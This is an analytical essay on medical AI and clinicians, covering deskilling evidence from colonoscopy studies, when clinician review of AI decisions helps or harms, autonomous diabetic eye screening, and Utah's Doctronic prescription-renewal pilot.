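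The better AI becomes dangerous if it suddenly gets worse, perhaps because of a software update or a new scanner. If its error rate rises to 10% while clinicians still catch only 20% of its errors, errors go uncorrected in 8% of cases, twice as many as with the original, less accurate AI. Resilience engineers value clinicians' adjustments most when conditions change unexpectedly, but clinicians may be least prepared to adjust after the AI has worked well for a long time.

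People can catch rare errors, though. Serious drug errors were rare in the Boston hospitals, but nurses still stopped many of the doctors' dangerous orders. Nurses could compare an order with the usual dose, the chart and the patient. They had to handle the drug anyway, so noticing a problem often took little extra work.

If an AI recommends penicillin for a patient who has just mentioned an allergy, the doctor can catch the error simply by having listened to the patient. A radiologist checking an AI usually has much less extra information to go on, because both are looking at the same image. To find a cancer the AI has missed, she has to search the whole scan again as if the AI weren't there.

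## Do clinicians lose skill when they rely on AI?

If working with AI weakens a radiologist's ability to read scans, she becomes worse at catching the AI's errors, even when she checks carefully.

A clinician might do worse without AI for several reasons. She may lose a skill she once had after handing the task to a machine or sharing it with one, which is called deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, describes this loss as gradual. Each decision to delegate may be reasonable, but together they remove the practice that kept up the skill. Trainees who learn with AI may never acquire the skill, which is often called never-skilling. An experienced clinician may also still have the skill but make less effort when the tool is missing, as a driver used to parking sensors might forget to look round in a car that has none.

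These problems need different remedies. Practice may restore a lost skill, but it won't help a doctor who has stopped looking carefully for growths they could still find. Never-skilling, where a trainee never learns the skill in the first place, is harder to notice because there is no earlier performance to compare with.

Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) cites a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey didn't test anyone's skills, though. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where hospitals already record how often each doctor finds an adenoma.

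### A fall in detection in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021 their four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible polyps and, as part of a trial, used it on some days but not others.

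In their main analysis, the researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations, while the doctors got used to the software. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference.

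The centres also became busier at the same time, which complicates the comparison. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that busier doctors may have had less time or been more tired.

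The extra patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas. The researchers couldn't fully adjust for this, because they didn't know why 37% of the patients were having the examination. They also didn't know how long doctors spent withdrawing the colonoscope, which is when doctors search for growths. A shorter search would have been the most direct sign of reduced effort.

Luck may have exaggerated the drop at some centres. The rate at one centre fell from 39.7% to 27.6%, while at another it fell only from 21.7% to 20.9%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which a centre tends to do worse after an unusually good few months. But regression to the mean should also have raised the rates at some of the weaker centres, and none of the four improved.

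The study's most puzzling result is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is better than the 22.4% they managed without AI in the same months but worse than the 28.4% they managed before they had it. If AI caused the whole decline, it weakened doctors' skills so much that they detected less even with its help than they once had without it. A change in patients or workload could more simply explain why detection fell both with and without AI. Chance could also account for the gap between 25.3% and 28.4%.

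These figures also lead Budzyń and colleagues to suspect that in many trials of AI colonoscopy, the doctors in the control group had been using AI on other days and were performing below their usual standard. If so, the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks this is hard to support without checking how each trial chose its doctors.

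### Lost skill or less effort?

Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. The researchers gave a similar explanation. They told GI & Hepatology News, in an article on The Hospitalist's site, that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior", and they suggested in their paper that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

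*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that the study's other measures didn't fall significantly, as they should have if doctors had lost skill. This is only partly right. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the ADR. The fall wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that nothing changed. The number of advanced adenomas found did stay the same, at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but these are typically larger and easier to see, so a slightly careless doctor might still find most of them.

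Skill loss explains another of the study's results less well. Among patients with at least one adenoma, doctors found an average of 1.9 adenomas in both periods. If doctors were missing more adenomas, they should have found fewer in these patients too. A change in which patients came for the examination could have left the average the same. But the study was too small to rule out a modest drop in that average.

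Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the Polish paper, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors who trust the software to spot polyps may focus less on spotting them and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. This could help patients when the AI is on but harm them when it is off. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described the Polish study as "hypothesis-generating" and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

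### No clear loss in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, because Norway's national registry records this without waiting for laboratory results. Yuichi Mori had also worked on the Polish study.

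| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. They seem to have kept some of this gain afterwards, but much of the apparent improvement came from a change in the mix of patients. People with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom doctors found fewer polyps, made up 26% of the first group and 15% of the last. After adjustment, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same before the doctors had AI and after they stopped using it (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

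That doesn't rule out deskilling among the inexperienced doctors. On average, their last set of colonoscopies took place about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss. Also, three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

The experienced doctors provide a better test, because they performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies in each phase and had less left to learn. Their odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, but its own interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89. An odds ratio of 0.8, which is a drop from 28% to about 24%, would be compatible with both studies, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

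The studies also measured different things. A doctor who began missing only tiny adenomas would have had a lower ADR in the Polish study but an unchanged score in the Norwegian one, which didn't count polyps under 5 mm.

Timing may matter even more, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. This would fit reduced effort, since doctors who know the AI isn't coming back have more reason to look carefully. It would also fit a real loss of skill that the doctors quickly reversed with practice.

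Another problem with treating the experienced Norwegians as evidence against deskilling is that they may never have relied on the AI, in which case they had little reason to get worse without it. It didn't help them find more polyps, and the researchers think some may have been reluctant to use it effectively. Some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing.

### An argument over Japanese data

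Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied one Japanese centre that installed AI in half its endoscopy rooms, so the same doctors worked with and without it. From 2021 to 2023 they tracked detection in 2,356 patients examined with AI and 2,356 similar patients examined without it.

Detection without AI didn't decline. Doctors who had started with an adenoma detection rate (ADR) of at least 25% improved in rooms with and without AI, and the others showed no significant change in the rooms without it. But as Pedersen and colleagues point out, doctors can improve over three years for many other reasons. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it can't show whether these doctors would have improved faster without it.

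Henry and East (2026) noted in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors had found significantly more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. Henry and East suggested that the software distracts doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths.

In their *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues report the underlying counts, which are 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, and 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. The two groups had the same number of patients, so the difference in high-grade adenomas is very small. The percentages both sides were arguing over (4.6% against 3.0%) make it look larger, and they don't match the number of patients. They may be shares of all the growths found, in which case finding more small growths with AI would automatically lower the AI group's percentage.

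The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss, but Okumura and colleagues think the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. The cancers averaged 20.6 mm across, which they think is large enough to be obvious with or without AI. This is a reasonable defence of the software, but it weakens their study, because if the matching failed to balance cancers, it may have failed to balance adenomas too.

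None of these studies compared doctors randomly chosen to get AI with doctors who had to wait for it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes such a test, in which teams receive a tool in random order and researchers regularly measure how well the teams do without it. A separate randomised comparison would give some teams extra practice. If practice prevented the decline, that would suggest the teams had been losing skill and not just making less effort.

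Until someone runs a test like this, it seems plausible that doctors who use AI on some days perform temporarily worse on days without it. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak.

### Can AI teach?

Trainees have no established skill to lose, so researchers have to compare those who learned with AI with those who learned without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) did this in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* with six Polish endoscopists, three of whom had trained with AI and three without. The researchers examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each endoscopist performed alone and without AI.

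The doctors trained with AI had an ADR of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for those trained without it. They also found sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to miss, in more patients (12.5% against 7.1%), and seem to have spent about a minute longer looking. Orzeszko and colleagues think trainees learned to examine the bowel closely because the software gave frequent alerts, including false ones.

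This result is the opposite of never-skilling, but it comes from only three doctors in each group. The 6,000 patients make it look more certain than it is, because the question is whether the training changed the doctors. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If the standard deviation between doctors is about 6 points, a 5-point gap between two groups of three would not be unusual even if training with AI had no effect.

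Small randomised studies of ultrasound training are also encouraging. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes one in which 12 trainee radiologists learned to classify breast ultrasound scans. Those who learned with diagnostic software scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, 45 first-year residents studied for an hour a day. The group that did best used a chatbot and spent one of those hours each week with a senior doctor who corrected the chatbot's answers.

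Studies outside medicine show how AI can get in the way of learning. Lenharo describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz about it afterwards, compared with 67% for those who didn't. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

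How people use the AI may explain much of the difference. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better in maths practice but worse when they later worked without it. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. Software that marks a possible polyp still leaves the trainee to examine it and decide what it is, whereas a chatbot that writes out a diagnosis can do the whole exercise for them. If this is right, results from colonoscopy may underestimate the harm to trainees who learn diagnosis with a language model.

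### When the AI is unavailable

The most obvious reason to care about lost skill is that the tool may fail. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, gave cyber-attacks and compromised computer systems as examples. The overall effect on patients depends on how often clinicians work without AI.

Suppose that AI adds 5 percentage points to the share of patients in whom doctors find an adenoma, and that these doctors find 6 points fewer than they used to when they work without it, as in Poland. If a share *u* of colonoscopies is unassisted, the average change in detection is

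5(1 − *u*) − 6*u*.

This is zero when *u* is 5/11, so average detection falls only if more than about 45% of colonoscopies are unassisted. A hospital that used AI for 90% of its patients would gain 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 6 = 3.9 points, although the other 10% would be worse off.

The break-even point depends heavily on how much AI helps. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. The gain was much smaller in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, a study of 17,604 colonoscopies in routine practice, where the rates were 29.5% with AI and 27.3% without.

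| Gain with AI | Basis | Average detection falls if unassisted share exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0 points | Pooled randomised trials | 57% |
| 5 points | Assumption used above | 45% |
| 2.2 points | Routine practice | 27% |

In the routine-practice study, doctors worked without AI in 31% of colonoscopies. Nobody has shown that their unassisted detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, but if it had, AI would have slightly lowered the average detection rate across all colonoscopies.

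The calculation should use the gain over doctors' detection rate before they had AI. If Budzyń and colleagues are right that control groups in some trials had already got worse, the figures in the table are too high. The assumed 5 points is less likely to be inflated in this way, because it is close to the gain in the American veterans' hospitals, where researchers compared sites with and without the software. But on the Polish figures, detection with AI was about 3 points lower than before doctors had it, so average detection would fall however rarely they worked without it.

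A point gained in detection rate may also prevent less cancer than a point lost allows. Henry and East argue that a doctor's detection rate predicts later cancers probably because it reflects how thoroughly the doctor looks. AI can raise the rate by marking tiny adenomas without making the doctor more thorough. If each point gained prevented half as much cancer as each point lost allowed, a 5-point gain would count as 2.5, and the break-even share would fall from 45% to about 29%.

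### When the AI is working

Clinicians also use their own skill to catch what the AI misses. Suppose software marks 90% of the adenomas that appear on the screen, and a doctor would spot 70% of them without help. If their misses are independent, together they miss 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%. If the doctor's unaided rate drops to 55%, they miss 4.5%, which is 50% more but still far less than the 30% the doctor used to miss alone.

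The loss would be more serious for growths that are hard for the software to recognise. In the routine-practice study, AI made no clear difference to how often doctors found sessile serrated lesions, which are flat growths that can become cancer. The Polish study didn't count these in its detection rate. In another letter about the study, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors who wait for the software's marks will miss what it can't detect.

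They also point out that current software doesn't warn doctors when they have exposed too little of the bowel wall. It can mark only what the camera shows, so its success depends on how well the doctor steers the colonoscope. Something similar may be true of heart ultrasound. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality*, AI guidance helped experienced users get better images but didn't help novices. The researchers suspect that the novices couldn't yet handle the probe well enough to benefit, although the sample was small.

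A skill that AI seems to make redundant may support others that the AI still depends on. For example, doctors may learn to expose the folds of the bowel properly by searching every fold for polyps. If so, a hospital that automates the search could lose both skills.

### Skills that medicine can retire

Not every lost skill is a problem. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, used to worry about younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery. If something went wrong, they wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix it. But the technology improved until surgeons could deal with many of those complications without open surgery. "Now, 15, 20 years later, they don't need to open the belly", Chehade said at a conference reported by Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*

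This is one surgeon's recollection, and some patients still need open surgery. Still, it shows that a skill is safe to retire when the new method can also handle its own failures. An AI that reads scans accurately but leaves the hospital with no way to read them during an outage doesn't meet this standard. Lenharo describes accountants who lost an automated system after using it for more than a decade and found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

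If all patients count equally, a new method can be worth adopting even if it erodes a skill that some of them need. Suppose keyhole surgery saves two lives per 1,000 operations, but five patients per 1,000 need emergency open surgery. If surgeons' lack of practice raises the death rate in those emergencies from 20% to 40%, one more patient per 1,000 dies. Keyhole surgery still saves one life per 1,000 overall. But the hospital could prevent the extra death too by keeping a few surgeons practiced in open surgery and on call, and the others could then safely lose the skill.

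## Would care be safer with no clinician in the decision?

Clinicians who work with AI accept some of its errors, reject some of its correct answers and may lose skill over time. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), Emanuel and colleagues argue that if AI keeps improving and clinicians don't, patients might eventually be safer with nobody reviewing its decisions.

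In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, who runs the American Medical Association, doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Vinay Prasad, an oncologist, replied that of course AI might come to make many decisions better than most doctors, and that doctors might make its decisions worse by overriding them. He saw little use in arguing about when that might happen.

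### The case for AI alone

The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians want AI to stay in a supporting role. Robert Wachter expects physicians working with AI to provide the best care, and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and colleagues predict the opposite for the five cognitive tasks listed earlier, from taking a history to managing chronic disease.

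They think autonomous AI could be ready for some of this work by 2030, but they leave surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures to people. They also exclude radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

The argument that care would be safer with no clinician in the decision starts from studies in which AI did better than physicians at each task studied. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) give the main figures.

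| Task | What the researchers compared | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a history | Favourable ratings in 159 simulated consultations | 85% | 50% |
| Diagnosis | Correct diagnosis ranked first in complex cases | 60% of 377 | 15.9% of 302 |
| Choosing tests | Average cost per case in 56 difficult cases | $2,396 | $2,963 |
| Treatment | Optimal recommendations for 461 real patients | 77.1% | 67.1% |
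| Chronic disease | Median time to the best insulin dose in type 2 diabetes | 15 days | Over 56 days |

Some of these comparisons overstate the AI's advantage. In the study of test costs, the AI also reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as the physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The consultations in the first row were simulated, and the insulin trial had only 32 patients.

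Even if AI is better than doctors at a task, a doctor who checks its work won't necessarily do harm. Emanuel and colleagues expect harm, partly because of deskilling and partly because people, especially experts, tend to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. Their article compares medicine to chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and computers alone had overtaken the best human-computer teams by 2017. But a chess player and a computer work from the same board, whereas a doctor can have information about a patient that the AI lacks.

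### Doctors with AI against AI alone

The broadest evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse. People with AI still generally did better than people without it. The analysis is therefore evidence against adding a weaker human to a stronger AI, but not against letting a doctor who would otherwise work alone use AI.

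A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues cite this in support, but the finding does not show that physicians made the results worse.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists three randomised studies that tested physicians, physicians with AI, and AI alone on written cases.

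| Study | Measure | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning score, 6 cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Management reasoning score, 5 cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Correct diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, the one usually cited, 50 physicians gained almost nothing from using GPT-4, which scored far higher when the researchers gave it the cases directly. But in the 2025 trial, 92 physicians using the same model did practically as well as the model alone. The difference suggests that the loss in performance from involving a doctor depends heavily on the task and on how doctors use the tool.

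Inexperience may explain some of the shortfall. A May 2026 editorial, *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, points out that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced language model. The physicians in Goh's trials also worked through each case themselves, with the option of consulting a chatbot, so the trials provide little evidence about how well a doctor can check an answer the AI has already given.

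Brodeur and colleagues (2026) reported six experiments in Science with a later model, OpenAI's o1. It scored 97% for diagnostic reasoning and 89% for management reasoning, while physicians scored 74% and 34%. The researchers also gave it the text records of 76 real emergency patients. At triage, when little information was available, it named the exact diagnosis or something very close in 67.1% of cases. A physician did so in 55.3%, or about nine fewer patients. The experiments tested the model by itself, so they support the claim that AI can outperform doctors but can't show whether doctors would have worsened its performance.

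All these models are now old. Even the studies published in 2026 mostly tested models from 2024, and companies have since replaced GPT-4, o1 and o3 with much better ones. Emanuel and colleagues dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT, yet they rely on GPT-4's score of 92%. This is mostly fair, though it looks inconsistent, because a new model will probably beat doctors wherever an old one did and might also win where an old one lost.

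Old studies are a poorer guide to how doctors and AI perform together now, because doctors have since had more practice and the software presents its advice differently.

### When a reviewer does more good than harm

Suppose an AI makes the wrong decision in a share *e* of cases, and a clinician reviews all of them. She corrects a share *c* of the wrong decisions. She also overrides a share *f* of the right ones and so makes them wrong. After her review, the share of wrong decisions is

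*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

Without her it would be *e*, so the review helps only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

A clinician who reviews an AI's decisions reduces the total number of errors only if she corrects more than she adds. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, it makes 50 errors in 1,000. A clinician who overrides 3% of the 950 correct decisions adds 28.5 errors, so she has to correct more than 57% of the AI's errors to reduce the total.

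If the AI is wrong in 1% of 1,000 cases, it makes 10 errors, and the same clinician adds nearly 30. Patients would be worse off with her in the decision even if she caught all 10 of the AI's errors.

| AI's error rate | Share of errors she must correct if she overrides 3% of correct decisions | If she overrides 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 57% | 9.5% |
| 1% | Impossible | 50% |
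| 0.1% | Impossible | Impossible |

In *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026), Emanuel says that if an AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who steps in is more likely to introduce an error than fix one. A reviewer who caught half of that AI's mistakes would have to reject fewer than one in 2,000 of its correct decisions to fix more errors than they introduced.

Doctors in experiments come nowhere near that. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues described earlier, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected 6% to 9% of the model's correct diagnoses and about 70% of its wrong ones. Even if they had corrected every wrong diagnosis they rejected, and overridden only 6% of the correct ones, their review would have helped only if the AI was wrong in more than about 8% of cases. The model was wrong in 20%, so their review probably did help.

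Some of the formula's assumptions favour removing the clinician. It treats every override of a correct decision as an error, but a clinician who rejects the AI's choice may pick a drug that is just as good. It also treats all errors as equally harmful. A clinician who wrongly refuses a repeat prescription may make the patient wait a few days, whereas an AI that wrongly renews a blood thinner could cause a fatal bleed. Suppose the AI's errors do ten times as much harm on average as the clinician's. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a clinician who overrides 3% of its correct decisions would then need to catch only about 30% of its errors to prevent as much harm as they cause.

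Clinicians who come to trust a better AI will probably catch a smaller share of its errors, but they will also override fewer of its correct decisions. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who catches half of its errors and overrides only 0.3% of its correct decisions still prevents more errors than she adds. But the formula doesn't account for the time she could have spent on another patient.

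The most important assumption is about what *e* measures. In an experiment, researchers compare the AI's answer with the right answer for the case as written, which may not be the right answer for the patient. Suppose an AI is wrong in 1% of cases when it has all the facts, but in another 4% the record lacks something that would change the decision. Its real error rate is then about 5%, and a clinician who knows the missing facts may still be worth having.

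### From written cases to patients

According to Southwick, Eric Topol objected that none of the studies took place in real-world medicine, so it "remains unproven" that AI outperforms doctors. His objection is slightly too strong, since a few of the studies used real patients or their records. But Emanuel agrees that there are far too few real-world studies, and blames the shortage on a lack of rules about regulation, liability and payment.

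*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* objects that the studies measure the wrong thing. Hospitals have learned over decades that better scores on measurable steps, such as following a guideline, don't always mean healthier patients. Ranji's example is the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, in which records improved but treatment failures didn't clearly fall. The trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit, but it illustrates how much easier it is to improve a record than to show that a patient got better.

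Someone also has to collect the facts before an AI can reason about them. A reader who commented on Prasad's post argues that this explains why doctors add so little in experiments. An expert has already assembled each case and removed the contradictions, leaving the doctor nothing to correct. In a clinic, the doctor may be the only one trying to find out what is true. The reader recalls a record that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate cancer screening.

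In 2024 Hager and colleagues tested how language models perform when they have to collect the facts themselves. They used the hospital records of 2,400 patients with abdominal pain and made the models request each examination and test. The models did markedly worse than when they had all the information from the start, and worse than doctors. But those models were weak even for their time.

Ferber and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with GPT-4o and o1-preview, using real emergency records. The AI correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases, compared with 78.1% for ten physicians, and it requested more of the relevant procedures (53.5% against 38.3%). So the difficulty Hager found seems to have been largely a limitation of early models. However, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that the simulated patients' answers came from discharge summaries. Hospitals write these at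 the end of a stay, when doctors have usually worked out what was wrong and which symptoms mattered. A frightened patient at the start of an illness gives less useful answers.

Bean and colleagues tested this with 1,298 members of the public in Britain, who each read a medical scenario and had to work out what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the full scenario named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. Those using the models often left out important details or didn't take up a correct suggestion. The models were from 2024, and a better one might ask more questions. But nobody can use a model's score on complete cases to estimate how safe it would be working without a clinician.

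Some facts will be missing however well an AI questions the patient. Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI system called Doctronic renew prescriptions after checking a national pharmacy database and questioning the patient. The *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which oversees the pilot, lists information that a full medical record might contain but the database doesn't. For example, a hospital may have stopped a drug at discharge while the prescription still looks active at the pharmacy. The patient may not mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease, or know that it matters. Aspirin bought in a supermarket won't be in the database either, though it can be dangerous with a blood thinner.

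An AI can also answer the wrong question correctly. A woman asks for more of her blood pressure tablets, and the AI confirms that the prescription is valid and that nothing interacts with it. But she has lost weight, her blood pressure is now too low, and the tablets are making her faint. She needs a different dose, which the AI in Utah isn't allowed to prescribe. A doctor might have measured her blood pressure, or noticed her holding on to the desk as she stood up.

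Some patients refuse the recommended treatment. Suppose the guideline recommends insulin and a man won't inject himself. A doctor might settle for less effective tablets that the man will take. A study that scores treatments by how closely they follow the guideline would count that as an error. An AI could also talk with him about his refusal, perhaps more patiently than a doctor with ten minutes to spare, but these studies use actors as patients, so they can't show whether the conversation would change a real patient's mind. Prasad points out that a specialist doctor needn't be the one to deal with a patient's fears. A nurse could do it while an AI chose the treatment.

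Doctors may also lack relevant facts about a patient. According to the Utah memorandum, American prescriptions are often renewed by a colleague of the patient's usual doctor, who works through a queue of requests and looks only briefly at recent test results. Emergency doctors may have only the pharmacy database and what the patient tells them. Utah already lets pharmacists give emergency refills without asking a doctor. An autonomous AI should be compared with this kind of care, or with no care at all for the roughly 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care provider.

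The office also acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. Emergency doctors can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. Changes since the last visit matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic was built for.

### Eye screening without a doctor

Autonomous AI already has a good record at screening for diabetic eye disease. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and treatment works best before patients notice any symptoms. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for this damage in photographs taken at an ordinary clinic. No doctor reads the photographs before the software refers the patient to an eye specialist, advises another test in a year, or reports that the photographs aren't good enough.

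Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, tested an autonomous system on 900 people with diabetes at ten American clinics. The software detected 87.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others (its specificity).

Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the disease. The software would find 87 and miss 13. It would also send 84 healthy people to a specialist. Of the 829 people it cleared, about 1 in 64 would have the disease. Most of the 13 missed would have another chance to be detected a year later.

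An AI test that misses 13% of cases is far from removing error, but many people with diabetes don't get their eyes tested at all. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered the AI test during a clinic visit completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way had an eye examination within six months. At those rates, the AI test will find far more disease than referral to even an excellent specialist.

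Some other products have done worse. Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) tested seven retinal screening systems on photographs of nearly 24,000 American veterans and found sensitivities ranging from 51% to 86%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a product is safe just because a similar one passed a trial.

Screening for diabetic eye damage suits a machine unusually well. It involves one disease, a standard photograph and very few possible outputs, and a specialist examines everyone the software refers. It doesn't require information about what drugs the patient takes or what she wants. But IDx-DR detects only what it was built to detect, so it would miss glaucoma that an eye specialist looking for diabetic damage might notice. The five tasks in the JAMA article are much broader.

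### Prescribing in Utah

Utah is testing something closer to what Emanuel and colleagues have in mind. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. In January 2026, the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic covering about 190 drugs for long-term conditions. Doctronic's AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or prescribe controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

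The agreement reduces physicians' review in stages. According to Healthesystems, a physician approves each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians check every decision afterwards, and from then on they review only a sample. But in Doctronic's own account, in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians check only 10% of cases in the second stage.

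The state's medical licensing board learned of the programme only after it had started. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused, and officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, so care was as safe as usual. That reply applies only to the first stage, and the pilot is intended to move beyond physician review of every renewal.

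Clinicians made this programme safer by reviewing its design, which they could do without approving each prescription. Before the launch, clinical experts removed several risky drugs from the drug list. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised further concerns in public, the May memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms that can itself cause dangerous ones. It also proposed that the AI ask patients about bleeding and recent operations before renewing a blood thinner, and that a physician see these patients after about 90 days.

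In the memorandum, the office considered requiring Doctronic to get each patient's full medical record or arrange a free video appointment. It preferred to have the AI recommend these steps and record the reason if a patient declined both. This keeps the service open to people without a regular doctor, but the AI may then have the least information about the patients whom nobody else is following.

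#### What the first results show

Physicians employed by Doctronic reviewed the first five months of decisions, and Fierce Healthcare reports the results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed those cases. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the figure to 97%.

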